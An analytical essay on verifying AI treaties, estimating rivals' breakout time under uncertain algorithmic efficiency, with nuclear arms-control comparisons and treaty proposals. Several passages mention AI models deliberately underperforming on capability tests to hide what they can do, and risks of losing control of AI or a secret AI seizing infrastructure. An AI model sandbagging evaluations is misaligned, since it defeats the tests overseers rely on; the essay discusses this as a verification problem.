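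In the game, monitoring would reveal a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of detection over a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching the 32% needed to deter cheating requires m × w to be at least 0.383. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperating instead of racing raises it by only 1.5, so neither would accept an m above 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

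Because chip stocks keep growing during the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Cooperation can be sustained until then, but mutual racing also remains a possible outcome throughout, so the result isn't a prediction that an agreement would hold.

The date is very sensitive to Gan's illustrative numbers. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could be sustained until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. Either a two-month delay in responding or compute that doubles every three months instead of every six brings the date forward to month 10.9. Gan also counts being overtaken as a strategic loss in itself. In his simulation, a leader who waits out the full 36-month pause falls behind the cheating follower, but still reaches the final capability level first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the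 follower would gain no decisive advantage from this breakout.

### If the rival's path is uncertain

Gan specifies the follower's path in advance, but a real analyst would at best know the lag, which many different paths could fit. Gan's comparison of alternative followers shows how much the path matters. Each follower below is six months behind and initially advances at the same speed.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Cooperation supportable until |
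|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 months | never |

An analyst could not tell these followers apart by comparing benchmarks on the first day of the pause. The analyst would need to know how much of the rival's progress comes from its own work, so evidence about distillation, theft and internal research affects the response window even if it leaves the estimate of *a* unchanged.

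Higher efficiency also shortens the window. The last follower in the table, which copies nothing, has half the leader's compute. If its recipe were three times as efficient as the analyst thought, and that had the same effect as three times the compute, it would catch up in 3.7 months instead of 6.0. The time falls by less than a factor of three because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed.

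Suppose, for illustration, that the analyst knows the catch-up time only to within a factor of two either way, and keeps Gan's central path. The chance that the window is already too short is then 9% at the start of the pause, 30% at month 12 and 50% at month 18.9. So by month 18.9, the apparent expiry date, the agreement is as likely as not to have become unsupportable already.

Averaging over the possible paths doesn't solve this, because the rival knows which path it is on. If the analyst thinks catch-up times of 12 and six months are equally likely, the average is nine months, well above the critical window. Monitoring set for nine months would have only a 23% chance of catching a six-month rival in time. That rival's expected payoff would be 2.7 from cheating and 2.5 from complying, so the monitoring would fail to deter cheating in the more dangerous case.

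### False alarms and missed breakouts

Every finding in Gan's game is true, and he notes that false ones would need a richer model. Real evidence about efficiency would often be wrong, so a government has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. If acting on a false alarm costs F and failing to act on a real breakout costs M, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a breakout is above

F / (F + M)

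If a mistaken restart would turn cooperation into a race, Gan's payoffs imply that a government should restart only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is breaking out. A false alarm would lower its payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. Waiting during a real breakout would give it 0.6 instead of the 1.0 it would get by racing, a loss of only 0.4. If a missed breakout were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 9%.

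The earlier gain test put the probability of hidden compute at 14% or 54%, and both figures fall between 9% and 79%. Depending on this choice, the same test result could therefore justify either waiting or leaving the treaty, even before considering whether hidden compute amounts to a breakout.

A high threshold also weakens deterrence. If the rival knows that the other side will ignore anything short of near-certainty, its chance of facing a timely response may drop below the 32% that made compliance worthwhile. But false alarms from a low threshold could destroy an agreement that both sides are keeping. If inspectors review the evidence every three months during the five-year pause in *AI 2040*, and each review has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Confirming each alarm with an independent check that has the same error rate would reduce this to about 5%.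 However, a two-month check would shorten the response window by as much as the delay that brought Gan's date forward to month 10.9.

At the 32% threshold for deterrence, a rival that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of succeeding undetected. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, 3.5 times the most that either country in Gan's example would pay for.

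For the same reason, a year without findings is weak evidence that a rival is complying. Suppose a government initially sees a 10% chance that the rival has a secret programme, and monitors at the minimum rate needed for deterrence in Gan's example. After 12 months with no finding, its estimate should fall only to 7%.

A wrong estimate of the efficiency multiplier *a* can cause a false alarm and a missed breakout at the same time. If the analyst thinks a rival's multiplier is 3 and it is really 6, inspectors might accuse an honest rival of hiding chips, and a real breakout would take half as long as the analyst expects. If the analyst overestimates the multiplier, inspectors could overlook hidden compute, and the government might react to a fast breakout that the rival could not carry out.

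## How nuclear agreements dealt with performance that counting did not show

Nuclear inspectors have also had to judge performance from a count. In Iran they could count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but the count didn't show how much each one produced. They could weigh plutonium without knowing how little of it a skilled bomb designer would need. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images but couldn't see how much each missile could carry.

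The term "breakout time" comes from the nuclear field, where it usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The physicist Thomas Cochran warned in the 1990s that stocks of weapon-usable material gave states without nuclear weapons "a dangerous breakout capability".

### Output per centrifuge

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. Uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, is slightly lighter than the much more common uranium-238, so the gas near the axis contains slightly more of it. One machine changes the mix very little, so a plant chains many together, passing the enriched gas forward and the depleted gas back, as the Belfer Center's *The Iran War* explains.

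Separative work measures how much sorting a job takes. It depends on the amounts of uranium that go in and come out and on the share of uranium-235 in each, whatever machine does the sorting. Analysts state a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU) per year, and breakout time then has the same form as in the AI case:

breakout time = separative work for one bomb / (centrifuges × output per centrifuge)

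The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* puts the enrichment work for a simple bomb at 6,400 separative work units (SWU), starting from natural uranium. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5%, which is suitable for power reactors, takes only 1,328 SWU.

In 2006 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation gave some figures for a planned plant on television, and the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2006) used them to estimate the output of Iran's basic model, the IR-1. The plant would have 48,000 centrifuges and make 30,000 kg of 3.5% uranium a year, using 10 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of product. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, and any of it that isn't in the product must be in the waste:

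share in the waste = (10 × 0.711% − 3.5%) / 9 = 0.40%

Given the three concentrations, a standard formula gives 3.64 SWU per kilogram of product. Multiplying by 30,000 kg and dividing by 48,000 machines gives about 2.3 SWU per machine per year. Other analysts used the same official's statement and got estimates from 1.4 to 2.7.

Estimates improved once inspectors had measured a working plant. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, used the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) data on feed and product to calculate an average of about 0.92 SWU per centrifuge in early 2010 and 0.74 by August 2011. Iran needed 5,860 machines for a monthly output that 4,820 would have produced a year earlier. Albright and Walrond could measure this decline without knowing whether ageing machines, poor manufacturing or damage from the Stuxnet computer virus had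 caused it.

Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010) collects 33 published estimates, some of which are for the design's theoretical maximum. The selection below includes only estimates of actual performance.

| Date | Estimated output (SWU a year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | 7–15 | official sources |
| September 2003 | 2 | senior Western officials |
| April 2006 | 2.3 | Iranian official's statement |
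| January 2008 | 1.4 | the same statement |
| December 2009 | 0.4–0.9 | IAEA reports |
| February 2010 | 0.5–1.0 | several sources |

The highest estimate is about 34 times the lowest. The first analysts were probably thinking of modern centrifuges, but the IR-1's design goes back to the 1960s. That would be the same kind of mistake as an AI analyst picking the wrong reference recipe. The estimates fell in steps as new data came out, and newcomers to the debate were often the first to publish a lower figure. By February 2010, the experts' ranges largely overlapped (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

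These early errors made Iran look closer to a bomb than it was. American observers instead underestimated DeepSeek, and under a treaty, underestimating a rival would be more dangerous than overestimating one.

Analysts could also calculate a centrifuge's maximum performance, whereas nobody can calculate a comparable maximum for a training recipe. Governments have classified centrifuge research since 1960, so outsiders have little data for checking their models, as Glaser (2008) notes. But computer models from the American centrifuge programme gave a maximum of 2.1 to 2.2 SWU for the Pakistani machine that Iran copied.

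An analyst sometimes does not need a performance figure for each machine. *Greg Jones Response to ISIS Critique of NPEC Calculations* bases its breakout estimates on the measured output of Iran's whole plant and treats the efficiency of the plant's parts as irrelevant. For AI, the analyst would estimate *a* × *R*, the effective compute a rival gets per day, from a model the rival trained in a known time on the same chips. This works as long as the rival uses the same training recipe and chips for the breakout. A plant's uranium has to balance, so inspectors can tell if some is missing, but a developer can hold back its best model, or train a model to do badly on tests, without leaving such a shortfall.

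### How the 2015 deal aimed for a year

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limits meant to keep its breakout time, which American officials had estimated at two to three months, at a year or more for about a decade. Iran could keep about 6,000 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges in place and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, all IR-1s. It could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium). It could test a few advanced centrifuges but not accumulate the uranium they enriched.

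The rough, illustrative calculation below shows why the deal needed several limits, a design that some proposals for AI now borrow. It assumes that the IR-1 centrifuge produces 0.9 SWU and a later model, the IR-8B, produces 10. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* puts the IR-8B's output at 10 to 15 SWU. The calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the machines and treats all the low-enriched uranium as 3.5%.

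| Centrifuges | Low-enriched uranium in stock | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s (as the deal allowed) | 203 kg | 430 days |
| 10,120 IR-1s | 203 kg | 215 days |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 990 kg | 106 days |
| 5,060 IR-8Bs | 203 kg | 39 days |
| 5,060 IR-8Bs | 990 kg | 10 days |

The 990 kg in the table is enough to make a whole bomb's worth without any natural uranium. Doubling the number of IR-1s would shorten the breakout time less than keeping the same number of machines and using a larger stock or a better model. The IR-1's output is also uncertain. Under the deal's limits, the breakout time is 773 days if each machine's output is 0.5 SWU and 387 days if it is 1.0 SWU.

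Each limit has a rough AI counterpart. The number and type of centrifuges correspond to the number and speed of chips, which inspectors can also check. A stock of low-enriched uranium resembles a strong existing model, because a state that starts with either has already done much of the work. The limit on centrifuge research corresponds to a limit on algorithmic research. It is the hardest to apply to AI, because a state needs thousands of large, precisely made machines to use a better centrifuge design but can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has.

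### Allowing for a bomb designer's skill

A breakout estimate needs a target quantity of enriched uranium as well as an enrichment rate. The 6,400 SWU above would produce 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA calls a significant quantity.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot ...", allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The agency plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much, and how often it inspects depends partly on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The glossary's estimates are seven to ten days for metal and one to three months for material still in spent fuel.

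The agency doesn't try to measure a bomb designer's skill, and for each material it applies the same figure to every country. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, argued that these figures were technically indefensible because a skilled designer could build a bomb with far less material, and much of the necessary knowledge was already public. They wanted thresholds of 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235, about an eighth of the official ones. Under the 3 kg threshold, the stock Iran could keep under the 2015 deal would contain more than enough uranium for a bomb, and the 430-day breakout time in the table would fall to about 13 days.

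The IAEA replied that it had repeatedly reviewed the figures, considering the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had not found enough reason to change them. It also said that its inspections had some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, so a theft below the threshold could still be caught. An agency spokesman, however, told The Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high, but that its member states set them. He thought lower figures could easily double the $68 million the agency spent each year on inspections.

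Cochran and Paine's example shows why lower thresholds would require more frequent shutdowns. In a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 15 kg of plutonium a year might collect inside the equipment, where operators can measure it only to within 10%. The uncertainty takes about five years to approach 8 kg but passes 1 kg in the first year. With a 1 kg threshold, inspectors would then have to ask for a shutdown so that workers could clean out the equipment and weigh the plutonium.

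Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, disagreed with the proposal. He doubted that terrorists could match sophisticated designers, and thought announcing a lower standard would be a mistake. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives 8 kg and 25 kg.

A cap on training compute is the closest AI counterpart, because it is also a single number that stands in for skill nobody has measured. Such numbers are partly political. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, and neither came from seismologists.

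The IAEA could leave its figure unchanged for decades because the disagreement was about a roughly fixed factor of eight. If training recipes improve threefold a year, a compute cap becomes wrong by a factor of eight in less than two years. If they improve tenfold a year, this happens in 11 months.

### Missile telemetry

During a test flight, a missile's instruments take measurements and radio them to the ground. This telemetry helps the missile's designers, but a rival with suitable antennas can record it too. The rival wants to know the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can deliver) and how many warheads it can release, which it can't learn from a photograph of a silo.

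SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, limited both qualities. To make warheads easier to count, it capped the number of release manoeuvres a missile could make in a test, whether or not a warhead came off. It let each side encrypt its telemetry except when this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". That exception was open to dispute, because a country that can't read a signal can't easily show that it needs the data to verify compliance. Ronald Reagan cited Soviet encryption among the violations when he abandoned the agreement in 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

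The *START 1 Treaty* (1991) replaced this with a much clearer rule. Each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from its missile tests without encrypting or jamming it, and hand over the tapes. It could make exceptions for no more than eleven flights a year. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, each side also had to explain the data format and provide a profile of the missile's acceleration. The same rocket accelerates more slowly with a heavier payload, so the profile helped the other side judge throw-weight.

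Each side could choose what its instruments measured, but it had to provide the acceleration profile, using its engineers' estimates if necessary. It didn't have to explain data broadcast from the re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead. The treaty therefore revealed how the rocket performed while disclosing less about the warhead.

An AI treaty could copy this by requiring a record of loss against compute for every large training run. The record would show how efficient the training method was without describing it. It would be harder to check than START's tapes, which a country could compare with signals it had recorded itself. A training run broadcasts no such signals, so a developer could invent a loss curve, and inspectors would have to re-run parts of the training to confirm the record. Small training experiments are also easier to hide than long-range missile flights.

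START's deadlines would be too slow to catch a fast breakout. A country had 50 days to hand over a tape, the recipient had 45 days to report a problem with it, and the sender then had 30 days to reply. That adds up to 125 days, while the rival in the earlier example, with 20,000 chips and *a* = 10, needs only 72 days for its whole run.

Sharing telemetry had worked, but it was hard to keep the rule in the next major treaty, New START. Russia argued during the negotiations that it should no longer have to share telemetry, and the dispute delayed the agreement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

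### Where the comparison breaks down

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control have no known major failures. He thinks that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips could be about as manageable as checking nuclear arms. This is encouraging for counting chips but offers little help in estimating a rival's algorithmic efficiency, *a*.

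Algorithmic efficiency can rise more suddenly than enrichment capacity. Iran Watch puts the IR-9, Iran's most powerful centrifuge, at 34 to 50 SWU a year, at least 34 times as much as an IR-1. It dates the model to 2021, but Iran still had only one in May 2025. If Iran had built thousands more, inspectors would have had a long time to notice. By contrast, an AI developer that finds a better training recipe can use it on every chip in its next training run.

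Copying is a less clear-cut difference between centrifuges and algorithms, because centrifuge designs spread too. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan passed incomplete designs and some components to Iran in the late 1980s, and more complete designs in the mid-1990s. But Iran didn't have 5,000 machines enriching uranium until 2009, and those produced less than half of what the design allowed. The drawings didn't give Iran the special steel or precise machining it needed. Stolen training code would need some adapting to different chips and data, but could be useful within weeks.

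Uranium also remains as evidence and can be removed. At the end of 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, which lengthened its breakout time in a way other governments could check. Iran's engineers kept their knowledge, which Iran Watch calls irreversible. An AI model is as easy to keep as the knowledge of how to make it. A state could promise to delete a forbidden model and the recipe behind it, but nobody could confirm that it had kept no copy. Daley concludes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model gives governments information but no warning.

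## Treaty terms that allow for unknown efficiency

Negotiators will never know a rival's efficiency multiplier as well as they know its chip count, so they would need terms that still work when the estimate is wrong. Under the breakout formula, T = E* / (*a* × R), they can lower R by allowing fewer chips, slow the growth of *a* by restricting research, or raise E*, the computation a cheat still needs, by withdrawing the strongest existing models.

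### A safety margin on chips

Suppose the parties want any breakout to take at least a year, and assume the earlier illustrative target and 40% utilisation. If *a* is 3, they can allow a country about 13,200 H100-equivalents. If *a* could be as high as 9, they can allow only a third as many, or about 4,400.

The right margin depends on how much risk the parties will accept. If a factor of three is the upper end of a 90% range, there is still a 5% chance that the rival is more efficient than that. On the same bell curve, reducing that chance to 1% requires a margin of a factor of 4.7, and reducing it to 0.1% requires a factor of 7.9.

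A country that complies and has 400,000 declared chips would have to give up 97% of them to meet the one-year minimum with no margin, and 99% with a threefold margin. Most governments would probably refuse, since those chips also run commercial services.

A treaty could apply its safety margin for unknown efficiency only to chips that a cheating country could use. A country could then keep a large stock if the links between its chips were too slow for training, or if the chips were in another country. Slow links stop being a safeguard once a state expels the inspectors and rewires its data centres. Keeping the chips abroad works for longer but makes the owner dependent on a foreign government.

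The margin makes it harder to inspect for hidden chips. If inspectors would otherwise need to find any site with 20,000 chips, a threefold margin means they must find sites with 6,700, too few for satellites to detect reliably.

### Limits that fall over time

A threefold margin lasts a year if efficiency triples annually, and less than six months if it rises tenfold annually. To maintain the same limit on capability, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit on compute. The table shows how fast a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall.

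| Years since the start | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency rises tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 10^20 |

If efficiency triples yearly, the limit halves about every seven and a half months. After a little over three years, it would forbid a training run as large as GPT-3's in 2020. After five years, 16 H100s could exceed the limit in about 74 days, and the strictest draft treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. A falling limit therefore eventually covers university laboratories as well as giant data centres, and chip counting becomes much less useful for enforcing it.

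The parties could schedule reductions in the limit in advance, but they would have to guess how fast efficiency will improve. If they assume threefold a year and the true rate is tenfold, the effective compute they permit grows 11-fold in two years. If the true rate is twofold, the limit becomes more than twice as strict as they intended in the same period. They could instead lower the limit whenever someone discovers a better method, which avoids the guess but misses any advance a rival keeps secret. A schedule of modest cuts, with extra cuts after known discoveries, seems better than either rule alone.

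Someone also has to decide when a discovery justifies lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and would give control to an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, partly because a small group can amend the terms faster. Plan A, the scenario in which the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040, leaves such decisions to bargaining between governments. When a critic of *AI 2040* called for a proper procedure, one of its writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. He thought that even case-by-case bargaining would be a large improvement on the present situation, and invited better suggestions. An automatic schedule would at least keep lowering the limit during a deadlock, when case-by-case bargaining would leave it unchanged.

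### Restricting algorithmic research

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is meant to slow the growth of *a* itself. They reason that models trained exactly at a fixed limit would keep getting more capable, and that algorithms will probably have improved a good deal before any agreement takes effect. Their draft therefore restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including research on reducing the FLOP that models need, and research that would undermine verification.

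In a post about cheating, MIRI argues that chip limits alone can't stop algorithmic progress. About two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's sample needed less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments, so strict chip controls would block only around a third. MIRI also proposes a whitelist of approved techniques, so that inspectors reviewing the code of any monitored run above 10^22 FLOP would notice any that weren't on it.

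MIRI's post includes a rough guess that if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. A threefold annual gain would then become about 1.4-fold, and the 10^25 FLOP limit would fall as far in three years as it otherwise would in one.

A ban on research also bans some papers, lectures and conversations, which raises a civil-liberties objection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the current path is riskier. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted stronger rules that would let only people with security clearances learn advanced methods and make passing them on a serious crime. A co-author of the plan replied that, besides the usual reasons not to restrict speech, this would make it harder for the public to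 judge AI risks and developers' safety claims. The reader cited American secrecy rules on radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such restrictions can last. Those rules do show that it is possible, but far more people outside government work on machine learning than ever worked on warheads.

Secrecy might also leave the two governments in a dangerous position. Another participant pointed out that if Chinese and American officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could then run it in secret. The reader who wanted secrecy agreed that this would still be very bad, and defended the restrictions mainly as a way to gain time.

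A third participant thought such rules would be hard to enforce, and imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that quietly makes its model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many unrelated complaints, so it takes months to respond. By then a European company and two American ones have copied the method, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over an ambiguous safety score. The participant doubted that the rules could slow progress by more than half, and had more confidence that governments could control chips and factories, because those are physical objects.

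MIRI admits that it has no working definition of restricted research yet, and Scher's later study of verification methods does not settle the boundary either. MIRI responds to doubts about enforcement by arguing that governments convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone would accept very intrusive checks, and that only a small number of researchers matter. The second point weakens as AI systems do more of the research. But there is a reason to try even on the sceptic's figure, because halving the rate of progress would turn a threefold annual gain into a 1.7-fold one and keep a compute limit useful for twice as long.

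### Capability triggers

A treaty could also tie its obligations to what models can do. For example, the parties might agree to stop all large training runs once any declared model can carry out AI research without human help. They wouldn't need to estimate algorithmic efficiency to apply this rule, because a model's test results reflect both its compute and its training methods.

The parties could also use test results to decide how far to lower the compute limit. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one that took 10^25 when the treaty began, efficiency has risen tenfold and the parties could lower the limit tenfold. They would have to pay for trusted tests of every large model and correct for distillation.

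The main weakness is that inspectors can only test models they know about. Those models may also underperform on purpose, and tests can detect a capability only once it exists. Setting the trigger well below the dangerous level would give more warning, but perhaps not much more if each new model speeds up work on the next. MIRI also objects to letting development continue under international supervision until a model reaches some threshold. It thinks this would carry a substantial risk of losing control of the AI, though a smaller risk than the present course.

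MIRI discusses a partial remedy for covert projects, in which international authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as they think a cheat might have hidden. If the shadow project reached the trigger, governments would have to assume that a covert one could have done so too. MIRI has mixed feelings about this. It resembles the security practice of hiring people to break into your own systems, but it also means doing the dangerous research to find out whether somebody else has done it. The shadow team could also fail to find a method that the rival had found.

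### Aiming for two to three years

A proposal published shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi sets the limits by breakout time, which is how long a party that broke the treaty would need to reach dangerous capabilities. Those capabilities would be fully autonomous AI self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks. As in the Iran deal, the parties would first choose a breakout time, then work out which chips and models they can permit. The author suggests an estimated breakout time of at least two to three years, to be confident that the true figure is at least one. The author admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks slow institutions need about that long to react.

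The earlier uncertainty ranges indicate roughly how much protection this would provide. The illustrative figures below are based on a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centered on the two- or three-year estimate.

| Uncertainty in breakout time (90% range, either way) | Chance the true time is under a year if the estimate is two years | If the estimate is three years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3.1 (declared chips, known target) | 16% | 6% |
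| Factor of 7.6 (hidden chips, known target) | 29% | 19% |
| Factor of 13 (declared chips, target known to within a factor of ten) | 33% | 24% |

Only a three-year estimate for a rival with declared chips and a known target comes close to the confidence the author wants. The last row may be the most realistic, since nobody knows how much effective compute autonomous self-improvement would take. In that row, even a three-year estimate leaves a one-in-four chance that the actual time is less than a year.

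The author believes that, at the current pace, developers are only one to two years from full self-improvement. Keeping today's models and chips would therefore miss the target. The parties could allow fewer chips, or they could withdraw models already in use by destroying their weights. The author's instinct is to destroy at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The two measures can substitute for each other, so a treaty that permits a weaker model might allow twice as many chips for the same breakout time. The parties would also keep adjusting the terms. For example, if a leaked method made training 20% more efficient, they might withdraw the strongest permitted model and return to the previous one.

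Withdrawing closed models would take useful products away from customers and gain only limited time. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, and the author estimates that the best of these are six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Destroying every closed model would set developers back by about that much, so chip limits would have to provide any further delay.

A state could also keep a secret copy of a deleted model, so an analyst would have to assume that it had and calculate its breakout time from that model. Withdrawing models would still help against groups that never had the weights, and it would stop other developers from distilling those models through public services. The author thinks Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation.

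### Whether to let compute or algorithms grow

If a treaty allows some progress, the parties have to choose whether it comes from more chips or better algorithms. The AI Futures Project would let the declared chip stock grow but limit algorithmic progress, because methods spread to covert projects and chips don't. Declared laboratories would then pull further ahead of any hidden one.

Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the extra chips would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. In the scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks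 in 2033, and a day or less in 2040. Plan A would also require companies to publish new algorithms, including those that governments then ban, so a defector could use all the banned ones at once.

One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thought these speeds were far too high, because more chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week to produce a result. This is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure, but even a tenfold speed-up would leave other governments little time to react.

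Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same kind of American control. If either side broke the deal, the other would shut down the violator's chips and bomb its data centres.

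Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, but he is most worried that they wouldn't choose to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here the same fear would stop a government from punishing a cheat. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would expect to lose its own. It would also fall further behind the United States, because the plan lets countries keep their pre-deal chips in protected storage. China's usable compute would drop from about half of America's to a tenth. The parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests, as one possible fix, letting AI systems order the bombing without human approval, but it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that.

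He leans towards the reverse policy, at least at first, which would freeze the chip stock and let algorithms improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could add chips later, whereas reversing Plan A would mean persuading them to destroy very valuable data centres. He accepts two drawbacks. Better algorithms could lead to smaller, cleverer models that reason in a form people can't read, and these are probably less safe than large models that reason in readable text. Better algorithms would also leak to covert projects. He would reduce the leakage by tightening security and favouring methods that work only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives multi-query attention, which saves memory, as an example of such a method. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models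 grew.

In a more drastic version of this idea, governments would dismantle the chip supply chain altogether. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but one author worried about a hidden project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, such a project would be tiny compared with the declared laboratories. In a world without large data centres, it could spend ten years making its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and end up far ahead of everyone else. The proposer answered that spies would probably find the project, that its chips would wear out after about five years, and that a secret AI would have no huge data centres or robot factories to take over.

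Plan A is safer if the deal holds but somebody cheats in secret, and freezing chips is safer if the deal collapses openly, so the choice depends on which failure seems more likely. Uncertainty about efficiency supports Davidson's side in one respect, because an open breakout with a huge stock of chips would be even faster if a government had underestimated *a*.

### Are chip limits still worth having?

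The best argument for chip limits is that they lengthen a breakout by the same factor whatever the rival's efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty leaves a state able to use only 100,000 of its 2 million chips for a forbidden run. The run takes 20 times as long whether the state's efficiency *a* is 1 or 10. Efficiency would have to rise 20-fold to cancel that delay, which would take 2.7 years if it grew threefold a year and 1.3 years if it grew tenfold a year.

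Having fewer chips may also slow growth in efficiency. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the length of task that AI agents can complete. In their model, spending on compute produces better algorithms, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too. But the model excludes a software-only intelligence explosion, so its results don't apply to the case that would worry governments most.

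The argument against is that a verified chip count could make governments feel safer than they are. One of MIRI's own researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. In the earlier example with *a* = 3, a covert project would need 482 days with 10,000 of them and less than ten days with 500,000. In both cases, inspectors could truthfully report that every declared chip was being used legally. A government that received such a report every few months might cut its intelligence budget or put off deciding how to respond to a breakout.

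MIRI expects the number of hidden chips to shrink as they wear out, but acknowledges that uncertainty about what a covert project could do would grow over years or decades. If a hidden project's efficiency improved 1.8- to 6.4-fold a year, the range given by the 2024 estimate, it would rise between 19-fold and about 10,700-fold in five years. The chip count would then no longer give a usable estimate of the breakout time, even though it would be as accurate as on the first day.
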